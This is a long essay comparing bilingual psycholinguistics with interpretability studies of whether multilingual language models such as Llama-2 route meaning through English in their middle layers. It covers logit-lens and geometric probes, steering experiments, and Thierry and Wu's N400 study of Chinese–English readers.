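# What research on bilingual speakers can teach the study of latent languages in multilingual models

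## What bilingual psycholinguistics studies and what a latent language is

Bilingual psycholinguistics studies how people who know two or more languages store, understand and produce them. Researchers cannot observe someone retrieving a word, so they infer how it happens from response times, eye movements and voltages recorded at the scalp. Researchers who study multilingual language models have a related difficulty. They can inspect every number inside a model, but the numbers are unlabelled, so researchers must infer whether some of them represent English. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) explicitly compares the two fields, saying that both use indirect experiments to probe the inside of a language processor and that psycholinguistics is the more mature.

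Some researchers think that a model's internal states resemble or pass through a particular language, called a latent language, whatever language the model reads or writes. The usual candidate is English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" and a blank for the Chinese. The models correctly filled in "花". But when the researchers applied the models' output layer to the middle layers, they got "flower", even though the prompt contained no English.

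Wendler and colleagues quote a news story in which the model thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment, and *LinguaMap* (2026) sums up several studies as evidence of an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon. A psychologist would ask more questions before drawing that conclusion. Suppose an instrument detected "flower" half a second before a human translator wrote "花". The psychologist would ask whether she needed the English word to get to the Chinese one or whether it just came to mind as well, and whether English is her strongest language. The psychologist would also ask whether a different instrument would have detected English too, and what this one returns when there is no word to find.

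### Reading a model and changing it

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 in Llama-2). It looks up a list of numbers for each token (4,096 in the smallest Llama-2 model) and passes the lists through a stack of layers (32 in that model). Each layer updates a token's list by adding amounts to its numbers, which it computes from that list and the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state.

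After the last layer comes the output step. The model multiplies the final hidden state *h* by a matrix *U*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token *t* a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

P(next token = *t*) ∝ exp(*U*ₜ · *h*)

A hidden state has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this step early, at layer 20 instead of layer 32. This method is called the logit lens, and it produced "flower". The lens always returns probabilities over vocabulary tokens, even if the state has nothing to do with a word, and it doesn't show any part of the state that has no bearing on the next token.

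The logit lens only reads a hidden state. Researchers can also change the state and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state in one run of the model with one from another run. In ablation, they remove a component. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, ablated the components of hidden states that several languages shared, and the accuracy of classifiers that had detected grammatical properties such as gender and number fell to near chance.

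Reading a model's hidden states and changing them can lead to different conclusions. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the last position of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the state at layer 16 from a run with English output switched most of the outputs to English. It made no measurable difference whether the state came from the same sentence or a random one. The content of the sentence began to transfer only at layer 17.

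Qian and Scherrer then looked for these signals with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a few active components from a very large dictionary. The switch to English was easy to cause, but no set of components reproduced it. A later distinction between related target languages showed up clearly in the components, yet changing the state at that position did not change the language of the output. So whether a language can be found in a hidden state does not settle whether the model is using it there.

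### What researchers can measure in bilingual people

A person's first language (L1) is the one she learned first, and a second language (L2) is one she learned later. Neither term indicates which language is stronger. *Plasticity, Variability and Age in Second Language Acquisition and Bilingualism* describes how an L2 can "leapfrog" the L1, and how international adoptees can lose much of the language they were born into. Researchers call the stronger language dominant, but they have not agreed on how to measure dominance. Hamann, Rinke and Genevska-Hanke (2019), in *Bilingual Language Development*, point out that some measure it by proficiency and others by exposure and use.

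English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese 0.13%, so English is presumably its dominant language. But a model that trains on all its languages mixed together has no first language, so theories about how an early language affects a later one may not apply to it. Researchers who want a model with a first language have to train one specially. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* In each round of training, they gave their models Dutch before English, with three times as much Dutch as English, to imitate Dutch speakers who learned English late.

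Researchers who study bilingualism also separate a word's form (its spelling and sound) from its meaning. "Fleur", "flower" and "花" are three forms with roughly one meaning. According to *The role of Universal Grammar and crosslinguistic influence*, the literature supports a shared system for meanings and separate systems for forms. Something similar could be true of a model. Asking whether its middle layers are "in English" would then combine a question about form with a question about meaning.

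Much of the evidence comes from priming, a change in how someone processes one item because of an item that came before it. People respond to "cat" faster and more accurately after "dog" than after "table". The standard explanation, described in *Positive mood enhances accessibility of unrelated concepts in the first language*, is that activity spreads from one concept to related concepts in memory and makes them easier to retrieve. Researchers can test for a connection between languages by presenting the first word in one language and the second in another.

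Brain potentials are small voltage changes that electrodes on the scalp pick up. The best known in language research is the N400, which Kutas and Hillyard found by accident. *Time is of the Essence* recounts that they showed people sentences one word at a time, some with absurd endings such as "I take my coffee with cream and dog". The absurd endings produced a large negative wave that peaked about 400 milliseconds after the final word appeared, while strange but possible endings produced a smaller one.

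A reaction time is a duration and an N400 is a voltage, so neither directly shows which language a reader activated. To conclude that a reader activated a Chinese word, an experimenter needs a comparison in which only that word could have made the difference. The logit lens seems to give more direct evidence because it produces an actual English word, and I suspect this is why people are quicker to believe it.

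### Four things that "uses English internally" can mean

The claim that a model uses English internally covers at least four different claims:

1. Translation: the model produces English words inside and then translates them into the output language.
2. Co-activation: English is active alongside the other language, but the answer does not depend on it.
3. Inherited structure: training on mostly English text shaped the model's space of meanings, and no English word need be present when the model handles Chinese.
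4. Probe artefact: the measuring method tends to return English words, for reasons that lie in the method.

Translation is easiest to see where models do it in the open. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, models that can call software tools, and gave them a translation tool. They translated into English, planned in English and then answered. One model, Qwen3, spent 50.5% of its tool calls on translation and another, Sarvam, 18.0%. Removing the translation step at first seemed to help all four models. With length held equal, removal made behaviour less consistent across languages, and it did so for the three models that translated heavily and not for the fourth. If something similar happens between the layers, then deleting "flower" should damage "花". The results of Qian and Scherrer sit a little awkwardly with this picture, because an English signal that arrives before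 any content is hard to describe as an English word awaiting translation. (Whether people silently translate when they read a second language is a dispute of its own.)

*Moving From Bilingual Traits to States* reports that comprehension studies routinely find words from both of a bilingual person's languages active, even when only one is in use and even when the two have different scripts. *Sub-Lexical Processing of Chinese–English Bilinguals* describes an experiment by Marian and Spivey in which Russian–English bilinguals looked at four pictures while they heard a sentence about, for example, a shovel. They looked at a balloon, whose Russian name "sharik" starts with a similar sound, more often than at an unrelated object. The Russian word was active even though it didn't help them find the shovel. *Language nonselective lexical access in bilinguals* found such competition between languages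 when people listened, but not when they read. If "flower" is active but unhelpful in a multilingual model, as "sharik" was for these listeners, deleting it should not make the model worse at producing "花".

Inherited structure is like a foreign accent. A Polish speaker can have an accent in English without silently speaking Polish, because learning Polish years ago shaped how she speaks. Wendler and colleagues come close to this view. They suggest that Llama-2 works in concepts that lean towards English, which makes English a pivot in meaning more than in vocabulary. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise propose that what models share across languages may be concepts and not English words. If so, there may be no English word to delete, and experiments would need to vary the mix of languages in training instead.

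The case for a probe artefact comes mainly from *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026). Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut applied several probes to the same hidden states, including the logit lens and a geometric probe, which ignored vocabulary and compared each hidden state with those typical of each language to find the closest match. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens assigned far more probability to English, while the geometric probe favoured the language of the question. In the two models they could follow through training, the probes seldom agreed at any stage.

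The English signal must still reflect something about the model, because the logit lens finds less English in models with more multilingual training. But nobody has a ground truth to check the probes against, so Bayazit and colleagues treat the latent language as a variable that researchers estimate and never observe.

### The linking hypothesis

The step that goes wrong here is what psycholinguists call a linking hypothesis, which connects what a researcher measures to the process it is supposed to reveal. Tanenhaus, Magnuson and colleagues (2000), in *Eye Movements and Lexical Access in Spoken-Language Comprehension*, argue that every behavioural measure depends on a linking hypothesis, that researchers often leave it unstated, and that no pattern of data shows mental processes directly. Their example of a modest linking hypothesis is that people read more slowly when processing gets harder.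 A slow reading time therefore shows difficulty, but not what the reader was processing or how.

The meaning of a result can depend on the exact form of the link. For instance, researchers disagree about how the size of the N400 depends on a word's probability, a question that *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* examines. Suppose one word's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and another's from 0.11 to 0.01. If the N400 is linear in probability, the two drops should have equal effects, but if it is linear in surprisal, the negative logarithm of probability, the second drop should have about twenty times the effect of the first (3.46 bits against 0.17).

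The linking hypothesis for the logit lens is roughly that if the output step returns an English word at layer 20, the model is representing an English word there. But training fitted the output step to the final layer, so its results may not mean the same thing at an earlier layer. The tuned lens tries to correct for this by adjusting each layer's state to predict the final one. If the final state represents a Chinese word, though, the adjustment may remove the English that the researcher was looking for.

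### What can carry over from people to models

Researchers who study models can borrow the logic of a human experiment's design, its theory of the mechanism, and the effect it measured. The design is the easiest to apply to models. In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) gave four language models the kind of sentence that human readers misread, such as "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". Readers first take the vet to be what the dog scratched, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "took off". A comma after "scratched" prevents the mistake. The study measured surprisal instead of reading time, and "took off" had higher surprisal without the comma in all four models.

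The two sentences differ only in the comma, so any difference in the response must come from the comma. This reasoning requires no assumptions about the reader's internal workings. It still requires good controls, though, and controls that work for people may not be enough for models. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) describes a test in which models had to work out what a pronoun referred to. They scored above chance even after researchers removed the half of the sentence that they should have needed, apparently because some words tend to occur together.

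Surprisal did not predict the size of the effect. Researchers can estimate how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds to human reading time on ordinary sentences, then use that rate to predict the slowdown on misleading ones. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) found that the predicted slowdowns were far smaller than those measured in people. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) shows that a fine-tuned model can close the gap. Surprisal theory therefore remains viable, but the result does not justify using an ordinary model to predict human reading times in milliseconds.

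A score means the same thing in two groups only if the relation between the score and the underlying trait is the same in both, a condition called measurement invariance. Psychologists check for it when they move a test from one human population to another, but *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) objects that people who give personality tests to models often skip this check. Reaction times are even harder to carry over to models, because a standard model sends easy and hard words through the same number of layers, so there is no hesitation to measure.

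Theories of mechanism are harder to judge, because similar behaviour can have different causes. Škrjanec and colleagues tested their models on sentences from Dutch–English reading studies. False friends slow people down or make no difference to them, but they became easier for models that stored both meanings under one entry. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles even for when a mechanism found in one model should appear in another.

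Still, some human patterns do reappear in models. *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading* (2026) compared models that shared a reader's first language with models that did not, and found that bilingual models capture some of the effects of that language on how people read English. This is evidence that the first language leads readers and models to similar predictions, though they may arrive at those predictions differently.

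## English words in the middle layers of multilingual models

Wendler and colleagues looked for English inside Llama-2 because other researchers had found that models often do better on non-English questions if they first translate the questions into English. Models might therefore already be translating internally, without being told to. As far as Wendler and colleagues knew, nobody had tested that possibility.

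### From tokens to languages

As a formula, the logit lens from the previous section is

*p* = softmax(*W_U* *h*)

where *W_U* is the output matrix *U* and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities don't indicate which language a token belongs to. "An", for instance, is common in English, French and German. So the researchers needed prompts for which the next word was obvious and belonged to only one language.

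The researchers built three tasks. In the translation task, "flower" appeared in the middle layers as the model translated "fleur" into "花". The repetition task used the same layout, but the model only had to copy the word. In the cloze task, it had to supply a missing word from a description, such as "ball" for the thing people use to play soccer and basketball. Chinese was the cleanest case because the researchers could choose 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations.

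Many of the French, German and Russian words take several tokens, so there is no one probability to read off. For these, the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word *w*:

P(language) = Σ P(next token = *t*), over all *t* in Start(*w*)

For "flower", Start(*w*) includes "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower". This can overcount, since "f" could also be the start of "fire". The method also fails if the words in the two languages begin with the same token, so the researchers dropped pairs such as "photographier" and "photograph".

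### The English phase

In the largest Llama-2 model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases. Up to layer 40, no token stood out in the lens's probabilities. Their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, was about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits it would be if all tokens were equally likely. From layer 41 to layer 70, the entropy was only one or two bits, and the English word was the most likely. The Chinese word overtook it in the last ten layers. The smaller Llama-2 models showed the same pattern, as did Mistral-7B, a model from another company.

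Copying a French word doesn't require English, but in the repetition task English still appeared first when Llama-2 copied French, German or Russian words. If "flower" appears even when there is nothing to translate, its appearance during translation is weaker evidence that the model is translating through English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may have to process the meaning of the words before it can identify the task as copying.

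Chinese was an exception. When the model copied Chinese, the Chinese word rose as early as the English one or earlier. The researchers suspect tokenisation, because all of their Chinese words were single tokens, against 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. But their Estonian test doesn't fit this explanation very well. Estonian behaved much like Chinese in the copying task, overtaking English in the middle layers, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

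Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama-2 translates into English. Their main reason was the model's low token energy, a measure of how far a hidden state points in directions that affect the output scores. In the largest model, token energy stayed at around 20% of a typical token's level while the lens returned English, and rose to 30% only when Chinese replaced English. So most of the hidden state had no bearing on the next token during the English phase. If the model had produced an English word and then worked from that word, one would expect the hidden state to look more like one that was ready to output it.

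They propose instead that the middle layers work in a "concept space". For example, a state in this space can represent the idea of a flower, along with context and information about the target language. It lies closer to the token "flower" than to "花" because the model was trained on so much English.

All of this evidence comes from reading hidden states. Nobody removed the English from those states and checked whether the model still produced the Chinese, so the experiment cannot show that the model used the English to produce it.

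Later papers have interpreted this same result in incompatible ways because they use different linking hypotheses. *LinguaMap* cites it as confirmation that models reason in English-based spaces, and *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) assumes, partly because of this study, that the shared space is mostly English. But Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, cite the study as support for the opposing view that concepts inside models belong to no language.

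### Models with less English

If the English in Llama-2's middle layers comes from its training text, a model trained on different text should give a different result. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 with two other models of the same size. Swallow is Llama-2 trained on a further 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese from the beginning.

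Chinese and Japanese share many characters, so the researchers chose 166 word pairs that the two languages write differently. They also fed each word's tokens to the model one by one and multiplied the probabilities, so a high score required the whole word. This was stricter than the score used by Wendler and colleagues, which counted any token that could begin the word.

On Japanese tasks, Llama-2's middle layers showed English, Swallow's showed both English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's showed almost no English when it copied or completed Japanese. Neither French nor Chinese was a main language for any of the three models. LLM-jp's middle layers showed more English when it produced French and more Japanese when it produced Chinese.

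The English in Swallow's middle layers could be due to the order in which it was trained on its languages or to the amount of each, and this comparison can't separate the two. Swallow was trained on English first and Japanese later, like a person who learns Japanese late, but it was also trained on far more English. Across its two rounds of training, it was given about 1.8 trillion tokens of English and 92 billion of Japanese, a ratio of roughly twenty to one.

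Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended the work to models for Chinese, French and Arabic. Models trained from scratch on a balanced mix of languages mostly showed their speciality language in their middle layers, while most of those that started from an English model still favoured English. One balanced French model, Lucie, sometimes favoured English words, which the researchers attribute to words that exist in both languages. During translation, the decoded language was first one close to the source and then one close to the target, a pattern they call a probabilistic cascade. For example, when LLM-jp translated "préparation" from French into Chinese, the Japanese word appeared before the Chinese one.

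Some of the decoded answers differed in content as well as language. When Llama-2 was asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, "nine" appeared in its middle layers before the correct "four" appeared in later ones. American schools start in September. "Nine" is not a translation of "four", so the middle layers cannot simply have held an English version of the eventual answer. They need not have held English words at all, because a model trained mostly on American text would probably associate school with September in any language. (That would be inherited structure, which the next section covers.) In a larger set of 49 such questions, Llama-2 again favoured American answers in its middle layers when the question was in Japanese, and the Japanese models showed this tendency much less.

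Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how Swallow's hidden states changed between layers 26 and 40 while it translated 30 words into Japanese, and averaged the changes. When they added this average to a state at layer 26, the decoded word switched from English to Japanese. The largest changes were in a small number of the state's 5,120 dimensions, which suggests that language and meaning are partly separable. But they decoded the altered state directly, as an approximation of layer 40, so the result does not show how the model's remaining layers would have processed it.

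Aya-23, a model from Cohere, offers a different test because it was trained on a balanced mix of 23 languages instead of two. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, Llama 3.1 and a Chinese adaptation of Llama-2 on 54 translation tasks. They added up the probabilities of each answer and its synonyms in 13 languages, and found that Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama 3.1 in eight of them. When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, Japanese words appeared between layers 20 and 27, although the task didn't involve Japanese.

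English was still the strongest language inside Aya-23, as Trinley and colleagues acknowledge. The example they plot is not a good test of this because the prompt is in English, and a model would be expected to represent a word it has just read. Across all three models, the output language affected the decoded languages more than the input language did. The output language made a significant difference for 12 of the 13 languages, and the input language did so for 7.

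These studies rule out the simplest artefact, that the lens returns English for every model, but they do not rule out a subtler one. A model's training text shapes its output matrix as well as its hidden states, so changing the training mix would change what the lens returns even if the middle layers of every model worked the same way.

### Free text and steering

Most of the tasks so far had one short correct answer. Schut, Gal and Farquhar instead had four larger models generate open-ended text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether an English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" appeared first as "water", "lake" and "sun". The grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

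Nouns and verbs often appeared in English in the middle layers before the model produced them in the output language, while prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya-23. For Mandarin, the share of words preceded by an English equivalent was 71% in Gemma-2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama-3.1 and 41% in Aya-23, which had the most multilingual training of the four.

These percentages depend on how matches were scored. Schut and colleagues gave GPT-4o the list of English words decoded for each output word, and counted a match if it found an exact translation or a close synonym. They checked 100 of its judgements by hand. The scoring was lenient, with "how" counted as a match for the Dutch "waarop" (on which), and "turned" for "bleek" (turned out). With a dozen or so candidates per word, some matches will be due to chance, and a useful check would be to measure how often GPT-4o finds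 a match for a word taken from a different sentence. Lenient scoring also helps less with a word like "du", which has no tidy English equivalent. But the Dutch "en" means exactly "and", and in the paper's example it didn't pass through English either, so the difference between content words and grammatical words is probably not just an effect of the scoring.

Schut and colleagues then used steering vectors to change what the models wrote. To make a model write about love, for instance, they took the hidden states for sentences about love, subtracted those for sentences about hate, and added the difference to the model's states as it wrote. They added another vector to keep the output in the right language. They counted steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and did not repeat itself. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors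 from the language the model was writing in.

This is better evidence than a decoded word, because the researchers changed a state and the output changed. They argue that if the concept space were neutral between languages, vectors from every language should work equally well. I don't think that follows. The model performs best in English and splits English words into fewer tokens (an average of 1.4 in Llama-3.1 for the words in the study, against 2.1 for German), so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages share. The vectors for one topic pointed in much the same direction across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Even if the best vector is an English one, it shows how a researcher can push a model towards a word, which may not be how the model produces that word without intervention.

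Another intervention in the same study fits the idea of a shared space fairly well. The researchers took a question about a country's capital in two languages, blended the hidden states for the two versions, and let the model continue from the blend. Accuracy stayed roughly between the levels for the two languages, and blending mainly changed the language of the answer. The models tended to answer in English, which Schut and colleagues take as a further sign that the space is English-centred. But the models could also represent facts independently of any language and favour English only when choosing the output language.

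Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that predictions develop through the layers in much the same way in every language, and broadly as they do in English. They infer that the models follow an English-centred pathway. But the similarity alone doesn't show this, because English would also follow a pathway shared by all languages. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* defends the opposite view with an experiment that deactivates a small set of parameters that seem to serve every language.

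### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit and colleagues compared three probes across up to 12 models and 27 languages, and their comparison is relevant to all of these readings.

The raw logit lens works as described above. The tuned lens first multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector, both learned separately for each layer. Bayazit and colleagues trained it on web text in all 27 languages.

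The remaining probe is the geometric one. At each layer, the researchers collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each language's states, which together form a Gaussian mixture model. Given a new state *h*, the probe works out how likely each language's distribution was to produce it:

*q*(language) = P(*h* | language) / Σ P(*h* | other candidate), summed over all the candidate languages

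It measures whether a state resembles the states that French text usually produces. A state can resemble them without being close to the vector for any French word in the output matrix.

For translation, copying and cloze tasks, the researchers scored known answers much as Wendler and colleagues had. Ordinary text has no single correct continuation, so there they let the model write a few tokens from a middle layer and had a separate program identify the language. Each probe therefore ended up with a set of probabilities over languages, which the researchers compared using four measures:

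- Entropy is how spread out the probabilities are.
- Dominance is the probability of the most likely language.
- Pivot rate is how often the most likely language is not the language of the task.
- Agreement is how often two probes give the same most likely language.

In an invented example, the geometric probe scores a French prompt as 0.7 French, 0.2 English and 0.1 Spanish, while the raw lens scores it as 0.3 French, 0.6 English and 0.1 Spanish. The dominance scores are similar (0.7 and 0.6), and so are the entropies (1.16 and 1.30 bits). But the two methods give different top languages, and only the lens result counts as a pivot to English. One measure isn't enough because it can miss differences like this. Pivot rate can also exaggerate small differences, since a lead of 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to count, so for some analyses the researchers counted only pivots with a probability of at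 least 0.6.

On the exam questions where the raw lens showed so much English, the tuned lens, like the geometric probe, pointed more to the language of the question than to English. The raw lens and the geometric probe differed most between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers, and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. Both showed little English in the most multilingual models.

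Three of the models show how the picture changes with multilingual ability. Apertus is an open model whose developers designed it for many languages.

| | Llama-2-7B | Aya-23-8B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on exam questions in 44 language groups | 27.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
| Logit lens, translation with no English in the task | English often stays fairly probable | Less English | Least English; the target language rises earlier |
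| Geometric probe, when its top language is not the prompt's | A mixture of English and other languages | A marked but temporary rise in English | Almost always a language other than English |

The logit lens detects the most English in Llama-2, less in Aya-23, and the least in Apertus. The pattern is less orderly with the geometric probe, which usually detects less English than the logit lens but detects a burst of it in some layers of Aya-23, a model with balanced training. When Apertus departs from the language of the prompt, it tends to shift to a language other than English, which would be unexpected if English were the universal pivot.

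The two probes also gave different timings for changes during training. Bayazit and colleagues followed Apertus and OLMo-2, a mostly English model, from 210 billion training tokens to about 4 trillion. In OLMo-2, the geometric probe already showed states well separated by language at the earliest checkpoint, but the decoded language took the first 20% to 30% of training to settle. Most of the changes in both models came in the late layers. In Apertus, the results of both probes changed abruptly between 20% and 40% of the way through training, but they agreed with each other even less than in OLMo-2.

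### How a probe can find English that isn't there

The output step scores each token by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that token's row in the output matrix. A two-dimensional toy example, in the spirit of a sketch by Wendler and colleagues, shows what can go wrong. Let the first dimension represent the strength of the concept "flower" and the second represent language, with positive numbers for English and negative numbers for Chinese. Suppose the row for "flower" is (1.0, 0.5) and the row for "花" is (0.6, −0.5). The English row has the larger concept value because the model saw the English word so often.

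Suppose a middle-layer state is (3, 0), which represents the concept of a flower but no language. "Flower" scores 3.0 and "花" scores 1.8, so the lens makes the English word about three times as probable. If a later layer moves the state to (3, −2), the scores become 2.0 and 2.8, and the Chinese word becomes more probable. A researcher would see English followed by Chinese and might well describe it as translation, but the model actually added a language to a concept that had none.

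Tokenisation can also make English words more likely to appear in the middle layers. If a concept has its own token in English but only fragments in Estonian, a state that represents the concept can resemble an English token but not an Estonian one. Llama-2 encodes many Chinese characters as bytes, and many unrelated characters begin with the same byte, so that byte is a poor match for any particular meaning.

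On open-ended text, when the model writes a few tokens from a middle layer, the language-identification program counts any English, even if it is unrelated to the answer. Bayazit and colleagues found that the raw lens gave English more probability here than when they restricted it to known translations. Some of that extra English may be relevant words that the restricted test missed, and some may be the model's most common tokens.

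The tuned lens has the opposite weakness. It learns to predict the final state, so it may remove English that was there. Wendler and colleagues rejected it for this reason, saying it would "optimize away" the signal they wanted. Bayazit and colleagues found that the tuned lens returned mostly the language of the task and little of anything else, which is consistent both with the lens removing English and with there being no English to remove.

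The geometric probe is also biased towards the language of the input, because its examples of French states come from the model processing French text. If the model always converted French into English halfway through, the probe would be trained to classify those English-like states as French. A low English score from this probe is therefore weaker evidence against an English pivot than it first appears.

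### What a disagreement between measures shows

Psychologists rarely rely on one task to measure something they can't observe. If three tests are meant to measure working memory, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. If they don't, at least one of the tests is measuring something else. Psychologists call such agreement between tests convergent validity. They distinguish it from reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result twice, because a reliable test can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy.

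Each probe for latent language gives fairly consistent results, but different probes disagree. For a given model and probe, Bayazit and colleagues got similar curves for questions about science, social science and the arts, and similar curves from base models and versions trained to follow instructions. Using 21 candidate languages instead of nine had a modest effect, lowering dominance and making pivots more frequent, because more candidates allow more errors. The disagreements between probes were larger than any of these differences, so they are not just noise. They also cannot come from different prompts or models, since every probe was applied to the same hidden states.

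Because the probes disagree, none of them can be treated as a direct measurement of the language a model works in. Their disagreement doesn't show that English is absent, or that the probe that finds less of it is the accurate one. A state could sit among the model's other French states and still lie closer to "flower" than to "fleur" in the output matrix, so a probe that finds French and one that finds English could both be right, because they measure different things. Agreement between probes wouldn't establish which language the model works in either. The raw lens and the tuned lens share an output matrix, so their agreement might only reflect a bias from that matrix, much as two questionnaires can agree because people flatter themselves on both.

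Psychologists also check whether a measure predicts something outside itself. A test of reading ability, for example, should predict how well children do at school. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran a similar check on four measures of how much a model's languages share. For 21 models, they compared each measure with how well the model could learn a task in English and then perform it in other languages. One measure, based on whether a token's nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages, predicted this transfer closely (a rank correlation of 0.90) and still did so after they controlled for model size and family. A standard measure of overall geometric similarity showed no association with it.

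A measure that uses Gaussian mixtures, like the geometric probe of Bayazit and colleagues, did poorly. It grouped XGLM, a multilingual model, with OPT, which was trained mostly on English, although XGLM transferred much better between languages (0.55 against 0.41 on the researchers' score). Holmström and colleagues attribute this to hidden states bunching together in a narrow cone. Before fitting the mixture, researchers usually reduce the states to the fewest dimensions that retain 98% of the variation. In several models, this left two dimensions out of thousands and discarded most of the information about language.

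Bayazit and colleagues compressed their states by the same 98% rule. Their main models were not among the 21, so the problem may not affect them, but it gives a second explanation for one of their results. The geometric probe classified language with low confidence through most of the layers of Apertus, which they interpret as languages mixing inside the model. Its confidence would also be low if compression had removed the information about language. Refitting the probe on the uncompressed states would show which explanation is right.

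## Unconscious translation by Chinese–English readers

The probes in the previous section all test for English inside a hidden state, and their results conflict on whether it is there. Psychologists can't look for a Chinese word inside a reader's head, but they can choose English words that are connected only through Chinese and check whether that connection changes how the reader's brain responds.

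"Train" and "ham" translate into Mandarin as *huo che* and *huo tui*, which begin with the same character and the same syllable. In 2007, Guillaume Thierry and Yan Jing Wu used pairs like "train" and "ham" in *Brain potentials reveal unconscious translation during foreign-language comprehension*. Wu's *The Nature of Cross-Language Activation in Late Chinese-English Bilinguals* (2008) describes the experiment in more detail.

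### Train and ham

Fifteen Chinese students at Bangor University in Wales read 200 pairs of English words on a screen. The first word appeared for half a second, and the other followed shortly afterwards. The students pressed one key if the two words were related in meaning and another if they weren't. Half of the pairs were related and half weren't, and half the pairs in each group had Chinese translations that shared a character. For example, "post" and "mail" were related and their translations shared a character (*you zheng*, *you jian*), "train" and "ham" were unrelated but their translations shared a character, "love" and "rose" were only related in meaning, and "apple" and "table" had neither connection.

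The students had started learning English at 12 or 13 and had studied it for about ten years, mostly in China, where teachers rely heavily on word-for-word translation. They had lived in Britain for 18 months on average.

The N400 to a word usually shrinks when the previous word makes it easier to process. It shrank for related words, as expected. It also shrank when the Chinese translations shared a character, though this effect was weaker and shorter. The shared character made no difference to the students' reaction times, and its effect on their errors fell short of significance (p = 0.08). When the experimenters asked afterwards, none of the students reported noticing the Chinese connection.

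Two control groups help rule out other explanations. Fifteen English speakers who knew no Chinese read the same English pairs. Their N400 responded to related meanings but not to the hidden repetition, so pairs like "train" and "ham" weren't simply more alike in English. Fifteen Chinese speakers who had just arrived in Britain and knew very little English read the pairs in Chinese, where the repetition was visible. The visible repetition reduced their N400 by about as much as the hidden repetition had reduced the bilinguals'.

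The English words in the pairs with a hidden repetition were longer on average, which produced a brief difference in brain responses, between 30 and 90 milliseconds after a word appeared, in both groups who read English. The English speakers showed this early difference but not the later one, so word length can't explain the N400 result. The result also appeared in a second version of the experiment, in which people heard the words instead of reading them.

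Shared meaning could also explain the result, because both Chinese words contain the character *huo*, which means fire. Wu's next experiment separated sound from writing. "Factory" (*gong chang*) and "princess" (*gong zhu*) share a syllable but not a character, while "account" (*kuai ji*) and "meeting" (*hui yi*) share a character that is pronounced differently in each word. Only the shared sound reduced the bilinguals' N400. The two *gong* characters mean different things, so shared meaning can't be the whole explanation.

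The timing of the brain responses suggests something weaker than translation, the term used in the 2007 paper's title. When the newly arrived Chinese speakers read a repeated character, an earlier brain response also changed, at 150 to 200 milliseconds. The bilinguals showed no such change. Wu concludes that the bilinguals reached the Chinese word only while they were getting the meaning of the English one, or afterwards. If so, they didn't need the Chinese word to understand the English, and co-activation describes the finding better than translation.

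The lack of any effect on behaviour may have been due to sample size. *Electrophysiological dynamics of Chinese phonology during visual word recognition in Chinese-English bilinguals* (2018) used more pairs with a hidden repetition, and people also responded faster to those pairs. Shared consonants and vowels were enough to produce the effect.

### Why Chinese never appeared

Many earlier experiments mixed the two languages, for example by having participants name pictures in one language while reading words in the other, or judge words that exist in both. Wu argues that this is artificial, because people who know that both languages matter may keep both ready or adopt strategies for handling them. In one such experiment, most participants said that the word in the wrong language "popped up" in their minds. Because the task involved both languages, this is weak evidence of how a Chinese student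 reads an English newspaper.

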